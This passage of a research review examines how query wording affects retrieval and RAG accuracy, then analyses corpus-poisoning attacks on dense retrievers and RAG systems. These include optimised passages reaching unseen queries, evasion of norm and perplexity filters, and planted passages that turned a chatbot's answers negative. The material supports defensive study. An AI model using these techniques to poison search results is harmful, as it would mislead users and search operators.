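| C | 3 | absent | 1.07 |
| D | 4 | absent | 1.00 |
| E | absent | 3 | 1.07 |
| F | absent | 4 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 4.14 |

The researchers then rescale the total so that 0 means identical lists and 1 means no match, but they don't explain how. Two lists of four with nothing in common have a total of 9.68, and dividing the example's total of 4.14 by that gives 0.43. Wang and colleagues use the same example and report a similarity of 0.38, which is a distance of 0.62. For two lists that differ only in the order of the last two products, they report a distance of 0.05, while dividing by 9.68 gives 0.01, and no single divisor produces both of their values.

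This makes it hard to tell how much two lists with a given score differ. With division by the maximum, two lists of 20 products could score above 0.8 only if they had at most four in common. The distances in the published examples are higher than this division would give, so lists with more in common might also score above 0.8. The score also depends more on which products appear than on their order. With division by the maximum, two lists with the same top three products in the same order would still score 0.80 if the other 17 differed.

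For most pairs of queries, the shop returned substantially different lists. "Purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" had no product in common among the first three results. Wang and colleagues give exact shares for 1,000 pairs that stayed in the log from April to August 2023. They also averaged each product's position over the five months and compared the resulting lists.

| Ranking Distance Score | Pairs, single month | Pairs, five months averaged |
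|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 57.7% | 47.1% |

The single-month column adds up to 101%, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong, but over half of the pairs fell in the worst fifth of the range. The distribution for the full set of more than 20 million pairs hardly changed over the same period.

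To see what set the worst pairs apart, the researchers sorted 500 pairs with a score of 1.0 by hand, then checked samples of 1,000 more until they found no new kinds of difference. They identified eight kinds in total.

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Preposition | "purple dress for women" / "women purple dress" |
| Abbreviation | "30″ marble top" / "30 inch marble top" |
| Singular or plural | "electric thing for kids" / "electric things for kids" |
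| Word order | "red watch" / "watch red" |
| Article | "heels" / "the heels" |
| Punctuation | "funding" / "funding." |
| Spacing | "24 x 20 outdoor cushion" / "24x20 outdoor cushion" |
| Joined words | "black swing coat" / "black+swing+coat" |

Wang and colleagues don't report how common each kind is, so nobody can use the list to reweight benchmark results. They suspect that some queries with joined words come from bots, so a logged query may not have come from a person.

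Word order is on the list even though it hardly mattered in Penha and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that shops rank products partly by what earlier customers did after a search. If "red watch" and "watch red" have separate histories of clicks and purchases, the shop can return different products for them even if its text model treats them alike. Benchmark models have no such histories. Also, one study measured changes in the results while the other measured their relevance, and results can change completely without becoming less relevant.

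### Whether different results are worse results

Wang and colleagues say that the inconsistency is not an error or oversight, because a shop with a vast selection can offer many equally appealing products in many orders. They also argue that if two equivalent queries return different lists, at least one list probably departs from the correct ranking, but that follows only if there is a single correct ranking. Suppose a shop has 200 equally suitable purple dresses and shows a random 20 for each wording of the query. The two lists would share two dresses on average and score about 0.9 under division by the maximum, yet both would have a perfect nDCG@10. The score also treats near-identical items with different product numbers as different, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

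Customers may still expect the same results. The researchers recruited 50 people who had shopped at a leading online retailer and showed each one 50 query pairs from the log. According to the paper, 80% of participants regarded 80% of the pairs as identical in meaning and expected identical results. The instructions may have encouraged this answer, because participants first read about a shopper who enters two "semantically identical" queries and expects the same results. The survey is therefore better evidence that the queries in most pairs seem to mean the same thing than that customers would mind seeing different results.

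Some pairs probably differ in meaning. One problem Wang and colleagues mention is that the shop's search returns one of the same products for "motor skate" and "skate motor", although the two queries mean different things. Their matching rule ignores word order, so it would count these queries as equivalent. They also observe that articles and punctuation mainly matter for the titles of books and films. If "The Heels" is a title, the search is correct to return shoes for "heels" and something else for "the heels".

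The product positions are weekly averages from a live system, which can change for reasons unrelated to wording, such as stock or new sales data. Averaging over five months reduced the share of pairs in the worst fifth from 57.7% to 47.1%. The paper presents this as a benefit of combining several versions of a ranking model, but it also suggests that part of the original difference was fluctuation over time. The study doesn't compare each query with itself in another week, which would show how large that part was. Short-term fluctuation is unlikely to explain most of the result, since 47.1% of pairs are still in the worst fifth after averaging.

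The 57.7% is also a share of pairs, not searches. The counts in the shop's records could correct this, but they cannot account for the rare queries that the filters removed, which may add up to a large share of searches.

Wang and colleagues then tested two larger ranking models developed at the company, with 48 million and 500 million parameters, on at least 2 million pairs. Scores above 0.9 were common for the shop's existing model but rare for both larger ones. The 500-million-parameter model had about twice as many pairs below 0.1 as the 48-million-parameter one, while the existing model had hardly any. This is good evidence that the larger models are more consistent, but it doesn't show that they rank products better, because a model that returned the same 20 products for every query would have a perfect score.

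A test of general language models has a similar weakness. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the two items in each of 400 pairs had the same meaning, and the models answered yes for 77.0% and 99.5% of the pairs, respectively. Every pair was supposed to match in meaning, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The test would have been more informative if it had included pairs with different meanings, such as "motor skate" and "skate motor".

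### Sixty real misspellings

The word-matching rule can't pair a misspelt query with its correction, because the two don't have the same words. Misspellings did the most damage in the experiments on random variations, so real examples are particularly useful, but they are scarce. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) needed a large collection of misspelt questions with known answers for *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, but found that none existed, so they simulated one.

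In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) released DL-Typo, a collection of 60 misspelt queries from the 2006 AOL log, each with a correction by a human annotator. The pairs come from the Webis spelling corpus. Zhuang and Zuccon chose 15 queries with an extra letter, 15 with a missing letter, 15 with two neighbouring letters swapped and 15 with a wrong letter. In three of the wrong-letter queries, the wrong letter was next to the right one on the keyboard.

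To find relevant documents, they ran both versions of each query through seven retrieval models on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. They pooled the first ten results from every run and graded them all, about 64 passages per query pair. The seven models include BM25 and versions of two dense retrievers, one based on BERT and one on CharacterBERT. The next table leaves out models trained on typos and adds two dense retrievers with more elaborate training, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2. For comparison, it also shows results on TREC-DL-2019 with one synthetic typo per query, averaged over ten versions of each. All scores are nDCG@10.

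| Model | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, as typed | Loss | TREC-DL-2019, original | TREC-DL-2019, synthetic typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.527 | 0.212 | 60% | 0.497 | 0.256 | 48% |
| ANCE | 0.606 | 0.340 | 44% | 0.645 | 0.448 | 31% |
| TCT-ColBERTv2 | 0.650 | 0.310 | 52% | 0.720 | 0.449 | 38% |
| BERT retriever | 0.722 | 0.283 | 61% | 0.608 | 0.298 | 51% |
| CharacterBERT retriever | 0.716 | 0.297 | 59% | 0.609 | 0.355 | 42% |

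Every model lost about half of its score or more on the real misspellings, except ANCE, which lost 44%. Unrealistic generators therefore don't fully explain the large losses from typos. The losses also seem to be 10 to 17 percentage points larger on real misspellings than on synthetic ones.

That last comparison is less reliable because the two columns differ in their queries and relevance grades as well as their typos. ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 did not contribute to the pool for DL-Typo, and 20% to 30% of their first ten results there have no grade. The choice of measure and benchmark can also change which loss is larger. The BERT retriever's mean reciprocal rank fell 55% on DL-Typo, but its mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results fell 58% on the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries with synthetic typos. The MS MARCO queries usually have only one relevant passage, so losing it affects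 the measure more than losing one of several.

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, trained their own BERT retriever on correctly spelt queries and obtained similar results. Its nDCG@10 fell 60% on DL-Typo, from 0.682 to 0.276. Its reciprocal rank fell 51% on DL-Typo and 57% on the synthetic typos. This confirms that the outcome doesn't depend on one training run, but the experiment used the same 60 queries, so it can't show whether other real misspellings would do as much harm.

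The position of a typo may matter as much as whether it is real. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas placed synthetic typos in different parts of MS MARCO queries. A dense retriever trained without typos had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.281 on the original queries, 0.151 with typos in random words, 0.118 with typos only in words other than stop words, and 0.105 with typos in phrases that also occur in the relevant passage. The loss ranged from 46% to 63% depending on placement, a spread about as large as the differences between real and synthetic typos in the table. The phrases in which typos did the most harm were mostly names. If people are more likely to misspell unfamiliar names than everyday words, random placement would underestimate the damage from real errors. Zhuang and Zuccon's generator avoids stop words, so it should underestimate the damage less.

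### What 60 queries can establish

Sixty queries are enough to show that the BERT retriever's average loss of 0.44 in nDCG@10 is real. Assuming the loss has a standard deviation of 0.35 across queries, the margin of error is about 0.09. Even a loss of 0.35, the lower end of that range, would be almost half of the retriever's score on the corrected queries.

DL-Typo is too small for finer comparisons. The difference between the real and synthetic losses (0.44 and 0.31) is 0.13, barely more than its margin of error, which would be about 0.12 assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 on TREC-DL-2019's 43 queries. DL-Typo has 15 queries for each type of error, so the margin for one type would be about 0.18, too wide to tell whether missing letters do more harm than swapped ones.

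Even a larger sample drawn in the same way would not represent users' errors in general, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose equal numbers of four error types instead of following their frequency in the log. The sample probably omits attempts to spell an unfamiliar word by ear, since these often change several letters. Their synthetic generator produces the same four types, so DL-Typo is best seen as a test of whether simulated typos affect ranking models in the same way as real typos of those types. The results are encouraging, since both cause large losses.

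DL-Typo also doesn't show how often people misspell, because every query in it has an error. Google reports that roughly 10% of web search queries are misspelt. At that rate, the BERT retriever's loss of 0.44 on misspelt queries would lower its average nDCG@10 by 0.044, or 6%, if nothing corrected the spelling first.

*Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) still uses the same 60 queries as its real-world test. Researchers would learn more from a few hundred new pairs, sampled at random from the misspelt queries in a log, than from further experiments on the existing ones.

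### Human and machine rewordings of the same question

Researchers can also ask people to reword benchmark questions and compare the results with those for machine-written versions. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) did this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents from a search system. In the adaptive form, the model also decides whether to search and what to search for, so a change in wording can affect both decisions and the final answer.

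The researchers took 500 questions from each of six question-answering datasets and produced six variations of each question: an informal version, a hard-to-read version, a statement, a command, a version with spelling errors and a version with grammatical errors. GPT-5-mini wrote five of these, and a program inserted the spelling errors. Two of the researchers checked 100 samples; one accepted 96% and the other 98%. Twelve volunteers also reworded 100 questions per dataset, with two rewordings per question and 1,200 in total.

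The study tested two adaptive methods. DRAGIN starts a search when signals inside the language model, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, suggest uncertainty. With Search-o1, the model triggers a search itself by writing a query. The table shows how often the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, contained the correct answer. The figures are unweighted averages over the six datasets, calculated from the published scores.

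| Wording | DRAGIN | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 26.5% |
| Human rewording | 28.4% | 22.0% |
| Spelling errors | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Informal | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Command | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard to read | 37.1% | 28.3% |
| Statement | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| Grammatical errors | 37.5% | 28.8% |

Human rewordings lowered DRAGIN's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the five variations by GPT-5-mini lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Search-o1's accuracy fell by 4.5 points with human rewordings but rose slightly with the GPT-5-mini variations. A test with only the language model's variations would have missed most of the problem. Spelling errors lowered accuracy almost as much as human rewordings did, but the errors were unusually dense. In the paper's example, five of twelve words are misspelled.

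Part of the gap could arise because the scores for the original wording seem to cover all 500 questions per dataset, while the human rewordings cover only 100. In a related experiment, the originals score 37.6%, which 100 questions can't produce in one run or as an average of three. If the 100 questions were chosen at random, this would add a margin of error of about 3 points to the averages in the table. That is too small to explain the 10-point drop with DRAGIN, but the evidence for a drop with Search-o1 is weaker.

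Jang and colleagues found that the human rewordings were shorter than the other variations but close to the originals in meaning. The language model also assigned them a lower probability per token than the originals, so a perplexity filter would tend to reject the human rewordings.

Rewording also changed whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model decided to search, for up to 55% of questions. That figure appears to count every question where at least one of the two rewordings changed the decision. If so, the rate per rewording could be anywhere from about 28% to 55%. On one dataset, the rate was 45% even when the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the model's output, so wording must account for most of the changes there. The shop study couldn't show this because it didn't compare each query with itself.

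In one example, the question asks which of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, has the director who was born earlier. After a person reworded the question, the model's first two searches were almost the same as for the original. By the fourth, it was looking for a Korean film director, and its results no longer contained the evidence it needed. Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which shorter, less predictable wording makes the searches drift, and this drift leads to wrong answers. Their evidence is correlational, and some of the correlations are weak. For instance, question length has a rank correlation of only 0.29 with how closely the model's searches match those for the original question.

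The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in language processing or related fields, and they saw both the original question and its answer before rewording it. Jang and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled rewordings, not as what a user would type first. In one dataset, Natural Questions, the original wording is arguably closer to real use because the questions come from Google's search logs. DRAGIN answered 41.8% of those questions correctly in their original wording and 33.6% after the volunteers reworded them. The drop shows that the system is sensitive to wording, but 41.8% is the better estimate of its accuracy for the people who typed those questions.

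## Manipulated documents and the range of queries that retrieve them

In a document-side attack, the queries are realistic by definition because users type them as usual. But it is uncertain how many of those queries retrieve the manipulated document, and a study can report a 100% success rate without measuring this.

### One document and one known query

Most experiments on document attacks, including *One Word is Enough* and *Led to Mislead*, test a document against a query the attacker knows in advance. The attacker edits or adds a document, runs the query and checks where the document ranks.

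Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, ran this test on nine dense retrievers. For each of about 50 queries from MS MARCO, they added one passage to the collection's 8.8 million. The passage opened with a fixed toxic statement and continued with text meant to raise its rank. The statement alone never reached the top ten results. Adding the query's words put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. When the researchers instead added text optimised against the retriever, the passage ranked first for every query on all nine.

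The optimisation requires a copy of the retriever, which anyone can download if the model is open. Passages made for one retriever mostly failed on others, except closely related models. The attacker did not need to read the collection.

A perfect success rate on known queries can still mean very little exposure. In the AOL log, a query with a popularity rank between 1,001 and 10,000 accounted for about 10 searches per million. A passage that always ranks first for one such query and never appears for any other has an exposure of about 0.001%. Testing on known queries also leaves out other wordings of the same information need. For UQV100, crowd workers produced about 58 wordings per topic.

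### Groups of queries on one topic

In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one document could raise its ranking for a group of related queries. They compare this to a shoe seller who wants clicks from people looking for running shoes and from people looking for hiking shoes.

The researchers picked 200 MS MARCO queries at random and added 19 similar queries to each from ORCAS, which contains real Bing queries but leaves out rare ones. For each group, they chose ten documents with an average position between 95 and 100, near the bottom of the candidate list. The target was a BERT cross-encoder that reranked 100 candidates from BM25. The attacker could see only the resulting order, so the researchers trained a substitute model to imitate the cross-encoder and optimised their edits against the substitute.

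The table shows three kinds of edit on the MS MARCO groups. An edit counts as a success for a query if the document moves up at all.

| Edit | Success on at least half of the group | Success on the whole group | Average gain in places | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert random words from the queries | 94.9% | 33.9% | 32.6 | 4.3% |
| Insert five optimised words | 100% | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% |
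| Replace 50 words with synonyms | 93.6% | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% |

The best method moved every document up for at least half of its queries, yet the documents rarely reached the first ten results. A document that gains 37 places from position 97 ends up at about position 60, where hardly any user would see it. A success rate based on changes in rank can therefore be 100% even when almost no users would see the documents. Inserting random query words did nearly as well as optimisation, so most of the gain may come from sharing words with the queries.

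Exposure also depends on the other documents in the collection. When the researchers kept adding new documents and updating the ranking model, the best method's share in the top ten results fell from 6.5% to 3.2%. When they removed documents instead, it rose to 15.8%.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested their attack on the same groups of queries. Their results show that one document can rise in the rankings for 20 known queries, but not how it would rank for a new query on the same topic.

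### Success over a target query distribution

To measure that, researchers need to score the attack on queries that the attacker has not seen. Ben-Tov and Sharif define success as the probability that at least one planted passage appears in the first *k* results for a query drawn from the target query distribution. With *t(q)* for the probability of query *q* under that distribution and *A* for the set of planted passages, this is

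$$S(A)=\sum_q t(q)\,G_k(q,A)$$

where *G_k(q,A)* is 1 if any passage in *A* is among the first *k* results for *q*, and 0 otherwise. They set *k* to 10 in most experiments. If the target distribution equals the user query distribution, *S(A)* is the exposure of the planted passages. If it covers only one topic, *S(A)* is their exposure among people who search for that topic.

Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who "knows all" has the exact list of target queries, as in the single-query test. One who "knows what" targets queries about a certain concept and has a sample of them. One who "knows (almost) nothing" targets queries on any subject and has only a broad sample.

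For the concept tests, the researchers chose eight nouns that recur in MS MARCO queries: Potter, iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. Each noun had between 116 and 494 queries. The attacker received half of them, and the researchers scored the attack on the other half. For the broad test, the attacker received a random 5% of MS MARCO's training queries, about 25,000, and the researchers scored the attack on about 7,000 others.

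A dense retriever gives each passage a single vector, so one passage can appear for many queries if the queries' vectors are close together. The attacker tries to make a passage whose vector is near the average of the sample queries' vectors. If the attacker can plant several passages, they divide the sample into clusters of similar queries and make one passage for each. A few passages can cover queries about Harry Potter, which occupy a small region, but queries on all subjects are spread much more widely.

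### Exposure on queries the attacker has not seen

The next table gives the share of queries for which a planted passage appears in the first ten results. The attacker knew the queries only in the single-query column. The concept columns are averages over the eight concepts.

| Retriever | How it compares vectors | Single known query, 1 passage | Concept, 1 passage | Concept, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
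|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-MPNet | dot product | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
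| MiniLM | cosine | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-MPNet | cosine | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The retrievers do not differ in the single-query test. One passage aimed at a concept is retrieved for between 5% and almost 100% of the held-out queries, with a median of 29%. Ten passages raise the median to 61%, although they make up only about one in 880,000 passages in the collection. When the target is queries on any subject rather than one concept, the success rate is much lower, even with ten times as many planted passages.

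Simple methods that work on a known query work poorly on unseen queries about a concept. On E5, adding the query's words to a passage put it in the first ten results for 59% of the known queries. Ten passages filled with sample queries about Harry Potter reached only 5% of the held-out queries on that topic, and the same method reached 1% for mortgages. The optimised passages reached 81% for Harry Potter and 72% for mortgages.

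Contriever is unusually easy to attack because it compares vectors by dot product, which increases with vector length as well as similarity of direction. A passage with an extremely long vector can therefore score highly for almost any query. A system could reject passages whose vectors are longer than those of any legitimate passage. When Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted their attack to get past such a check on Contriever-MS, its success on concepts was 9.6%, compared with 99.9% without the check. They point out that earlier studies of corpus poisoning often used Contriever and so may have overstated the range of queries for which other retrievers return planted passages.

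Filters for unnatural text are less effective. A perplexity filter removed the optimised text, which is mostly gibberish. But when the researchers also optimised for fluency or used a much shorter text, the attack on E5 kept most of its success after filtering.

Newer architectures can also be vulnerable. With ten passages per concept, the attack reached 53% of held-out queries on GTE-ModernBERT, 43% on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella, the last two of which are built on large language models. On Qwen3-Embedding, the share of queries reached varied by concept, from 26% for iPhone to 74% for Potter. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the smaller concepts have only about 60 held-out queries each, giving a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points.

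The broad attack could also become more effective. The researchers calculated how often hypothetical passages would appear in results if their vectors lay exactly at the centre of each cluster, though they did not find text that produces such vectors. On E5, 100 of these passages would appear for 47% of queries on any subject, about five times the real attack's share. On MiniLM they would appear for only 1.3%, so better optimisation of the same kind would hardly help there.

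### How different the held-out queries are

The held-out queries come from the same source as the attacker's sample, and some are nearly identical to sample queries. To measure the effect of this overlap, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of held-out queries least similar to any query in the sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgage. Overlap between the two halves therefore explains part of the result but not most of it.

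Another limitation is that the researchers found the queries for each concept by searching for a noun. The test therefore omits queries about Hogwarts that don't name Harry Potter, even though the people asking them want the same kind of information. The results cover queries that share a word as well as a subject. It may be harder to get a manipulated document retrieved for queries about the same subject that use entirely different words.

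An attacker could also succeed without a sample of real queries. Passages optimised on roughly 250 queries per concept, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from three examples, sometimes did as well as those optimised on the real sample. This is surprising because machine-written queries differ so much from human ones. A likely reason is that the attack needs only the approximate average of the queries' vectors, which a synthetic sample can match even if people would not type its individual queries.

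The researchers repeated the broad attack with the queries and passages of Natural Questions.

| Retriever | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 53.9% | 73.1% |
| ANCE | 12.9% | 41.3% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 45.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 3.7% |

Exposure was higher on Natural Questions for all four retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this to MS MARCO's more challenging queries. Collection size may matter too. The Natural Questions collection has 2.68 million passages, less than a third as many as MS MARCO's, so the same 100 planted passages have fewer competitors.

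The same problem affects the tests in which passages made with MS MARCO queries were retrieved for queries from other datasets. These passages did particularly well on narrow subjects such as finance and science, and the researchers suggest that an attack built from varied queries also works on narrower sets. But SciFact, the science dataset, has only 5,183 documents, so adding 100 malicious passages makes them almost 2% of its collection, compared with about 0.001% of MS MARCO's.

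Two case studies used queries written by language models. In one, the researchers planted ten passages about an invented phone brand in MS MARCO, along with 200 promoting real brands. The invented brand appeared in the first ten results for 76% of held-out questions written as if by people choosing a phone, about as often as the iPhone. Ten copies of its advertisement without the optimised text never appeared.

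In the other, they inserted the ten Potter passages from the earlier experiment into the text of the Harry Potter books, which a chat application then searched. A planted passage was among the first three results for 13 of 20 questions, and the chatbot's answer was negative about Harry Potter for seven. The passages can therefore work with new queries and a new collection, even after the application has split the text into pieces. However, the sample is small, and the questions favoured the attack. For example, one question was whether Harry Potter is egotistic, and the planted statement was that he is self-absorbed.

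### From success rate to exposure

A fall in success from 100% to 70% to 9.5% might suggest that E5 users have little to fear from the broad attack. The order reverses when success is converted to exposure. If the target distribution is the user query distribution limited to a topic *T*, and *p(T)* is the share of all queries that concern the topic, then

$$\text{exposure}\ \ge\ p(T)\,S(A)$$

The inequality accounts for the possibility that the planted passages also appear for queries outside the topic. The next table applies the inequality to E5, with vaccines as the concept. It assumes that the 494 vaccine queries come from all of MS MARCO's half a million queries, weights all of those queries equally, and uses the average success across the eight concepts.

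| Target | Passages | Success on target | Target's share of queries | Exposure per million queries | Exposure per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% | 0.0002% | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccines | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 70 |
| Any subject | 100 | 9.5% | 100% | 95,000 | 950 |

The attack with the lowest success rate has by far the highest exposure, even per passage. These figures are not estimates for a working search engine, because MS MARCO contains mostly informational queries, and a popular query makes up a much larger share of real traffic than of a list of distinct queries. But the differences are so large that reweighting the queries to match real traffic would probably not reverse the order of the attacks for a typical known query.

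An attacker may not benefit from exposure on unrelated queries. Someone who spreads misinformation about vaccines, for example, gains little when the passage appears for a query about tyre pressure. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore regard the concept-level attack as the most realistic. But an irrelevant planted passage on 9.5% of results pages would be a serious problem for a search operator even if no one profited from it.

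### Knowing part of the query

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker part of the query itself rather than a sample of similar queries. For each query, they planted five documents containing some or all of its words followed by unrelated text. They tested each query against the original collection plus its own five documents.

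The queries came from SciFact and from NFCorpus, a medical dataset with 3,633 documents. The main retriever, Hybrid, combines BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method that represents texts as vectors based on which words occur together. When the planted documents contained the full query, at least one appeared in the first ten results for every SciFact query and 91% of NFCorpus queries. A single planted document was enough for every SciFact query.

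The researchers then limited the attacker to two or four words, which they picked at random from the query after excluding stop words, words of fewer than three letters and words that do not occur in the collection. The row for shorter SciFact queries was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Queries | Average usable terms | Share of terms known, two words | Exposure, two words | Share of terms known, four words | Exposure, four words |
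|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, 162 queries with eight terms or more | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, 138 shorter queries | 5.6 | 37% | 64% | 74% | 99% |
| NFCorpus, 323 queries | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

On the long SciFact queries, an attacker who knew a fifth of the usable terms still got a document into the first ten results about 40% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need the full wording. Doubling the number of words more than doubled exposure.

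The NFCorpus figures look even more alarming mostly because the queries are short. Two words cover all the usable terms in 57.6% of NFCorpus queries, and four words cover them all in 90.7%, so in those cases the attacker knows practically the entire query. The 84.8% figure is therefore not evidence that partial knowledge is enough, and averaging it with the SciFact results would hide the difference. Sung and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the query that the attacker knows alongside the number of words.

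Many real queries are short. Keyword queries from people seeking a specific answer averaged 3.8 words in White and colleagues' log, so two correct words would often make up at least half the query. A manipulated document also faces more competition when the query is short, because a large collection may hold thousands of legitimate documents that contain both words, while the small collections in this experiment have few. Five documents for each query are about 0.1% of SciFact, and the same share of MS MARCO would be about 8,500.

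Short queries also make these attacks hard to filter. The researchers tried rejecting any document that contained at least 95% of the query's terms, giving rare terms more weight. This removed the documents that contained the full query on both datasets. But on NFCorpus it also halved Hybrid's nDCG@10 when there was no attack, from 0.267 to 0.134, presumably because relevant documents often contain both words of a two-word query. On SciFact the normal results barely declined, but documents made from four words still appeared for 78% of queries.

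Sung and colleagues describe their conditions as stress assumptions, not estimates of how often attacks happen. The 39.5% is the probability of exposure when an attacker has planted five documents with two words from the exact query a user then submits. Estimating a rate for real searches would require knowing how often attackers do this and how well they guess the words. Planted documents can also appear in the results without displacing every relevant document. With five full-query documents planted, Hybrid's first ten results on SciFact still included a relevant document for 54.7% of queries.

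In another part of the study, the researchers added the planted documents for all 300 SciFact queries to the collection together, 1,500 in total, each containing one full query. Hybrid's first ten results for each query then included 6.3 planted documents on average, so each planted document appeared for about 1.3 queries on average, including the one it targeted. The documents competed with one another for the ten places, so a document planted alone might reach a few more queries. Even so, copying a query seems to produce a document that appears for that query and few others.

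### People competing for three queries

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and colleagues (2024) organised ranking competitions in which 84 students wrote documents on 30 topics from UQV100. Each topic came with three of the queries crowd workers had written for it, selected to differ both in their words and in the documents they retrieved. The students tried to rank well for all three queries with one document of at most 150 words.

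Each game had five documents, two or three written by students and the rest by programs, most of which used GPT-3.5. After each of the ten rounds, the students saw every document and its rank, and could revise their own. They did not know how the ranking model worked, and they earned a course grade bonus based on their median reciprocal rank over the three queries.

Each competition used one of two ranking models. One was a BERT cross-encoder. The other, LambdaMART, calculated a score from nine features of the query and document, including BM25 and the BERT model's score. For each model, one competition allowed generative AI tools and one did not. The table covers students' documents that ranked first for at least one query.

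| Competition | Won one query | Won two | Won all three | Average rank on the queries not won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, AI tools | 17.9% | 17.0% | 65.1% | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Feature-based, no AI tools | 17.7% | 15.2% | 67.0% | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| BERT, AI tools | 62.9% | 28.5% | 8.6% | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| BERT, no AI tools | 65.7% | 27.6% | 6.7% | 3.2 to 3.5 |

About two thirds of winning documents won all three queries under the feature-based model, compared with fewer than one in eleven under BERT. If the winner of each query were chosen at random from the five documents, 79% of winning documents would win one query, 20% would win two and 2% would win all three. The BERT results are not far from this. On the queries they did not win, BERT's winning documents had average ranks barely better than 3.5, the average expected if they were placed at random below first.

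The feature-based model's design probably makes it easier for one document to win for several wordings of a query. Four of its nine features, such as the document's length and the variety of its words, don't depend on the query, so a document that does well on these gains the same advantage for every wording. BERT has no separate query-independent features, and its rankings for the three queries differed much more than the feature-based model's did.

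At least two of three assessors judged over 97% of the students' documents relevant to the topic. The competitions therefore measure how hard it is to rank first among several relevant documents for different wordings of the same information need, rather than whether useless documents can trick a model. Students tended to copy features of earlier winners, which helps less if each query has a different winner.

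Nachimovsky and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of this competition mathematically. Each document divides its emphasis among *m* queries, and the emphasis adds up to at most 1. A document's score for a query increases with its emphasis on that query up to a point *p*, then decreases. Each publisher wants to be first for as many queries as possible. With two publishers and more than two queries, a stable outcome, where neither publisher could gain by changing their document, exists exactly when

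$$p\le\frac{1}{m-1}$$

With three queries, *p* can be at most one half. If the ideal emphasis is higher than one half, no document can reach it for two queries at once. Whatever one publisher writes, the other can put slightly more emphasis on the two queries that the first document covers least and win both. The first publisher then has a reason to respond, and the changes never end. With a single query, a stable outcome always exists. The rankers in the real competitions do not follow this simple rule, but the model shows why serving several queries with one document can involve a trade-off even when the queries share a topic.

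### Why narrow and broad reach can both hold

Students' documents rarely won all three queries on a topic, whereas ten optimised passages appeared for most held-out queries on a concept. The results differ partly because the two experiments used different measures of success. A student's document had to rank first among relevant rivals, which is much stricter than Ben-Tov and Sharif's requirement that a passage appear somewhere in the first ten results. Each game has only five documents, so every student would have a success rate of 100% by Ben-Tov and Sharif's measure.

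The number of documents also affects how many queries they reach. Each student had one document per game. A single optimised passage reached a median of 29% of the held-out queries on a concept, compared with 61% for ten passages that each covered a different cluster of queries, so an attacker who can plant many passages doesn't need one that suits every wording.

The students also worked under tighter restrictions than Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker. They had to write readable text for an unknown ranking model, and they received feedback only once per round while their rivals kept improving. The attacker could calculate the effect of each change on a known model, add gibberish and compete with passages that stayed the same. The students also had less reason to try for a third win, because their bonus depended on the median and coming first for two queries earned the full amount, as one student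 explained in a prompt to an AI tool. The same rule applied under the feature-based model, however, so it can't explain the difference between the two rankers.

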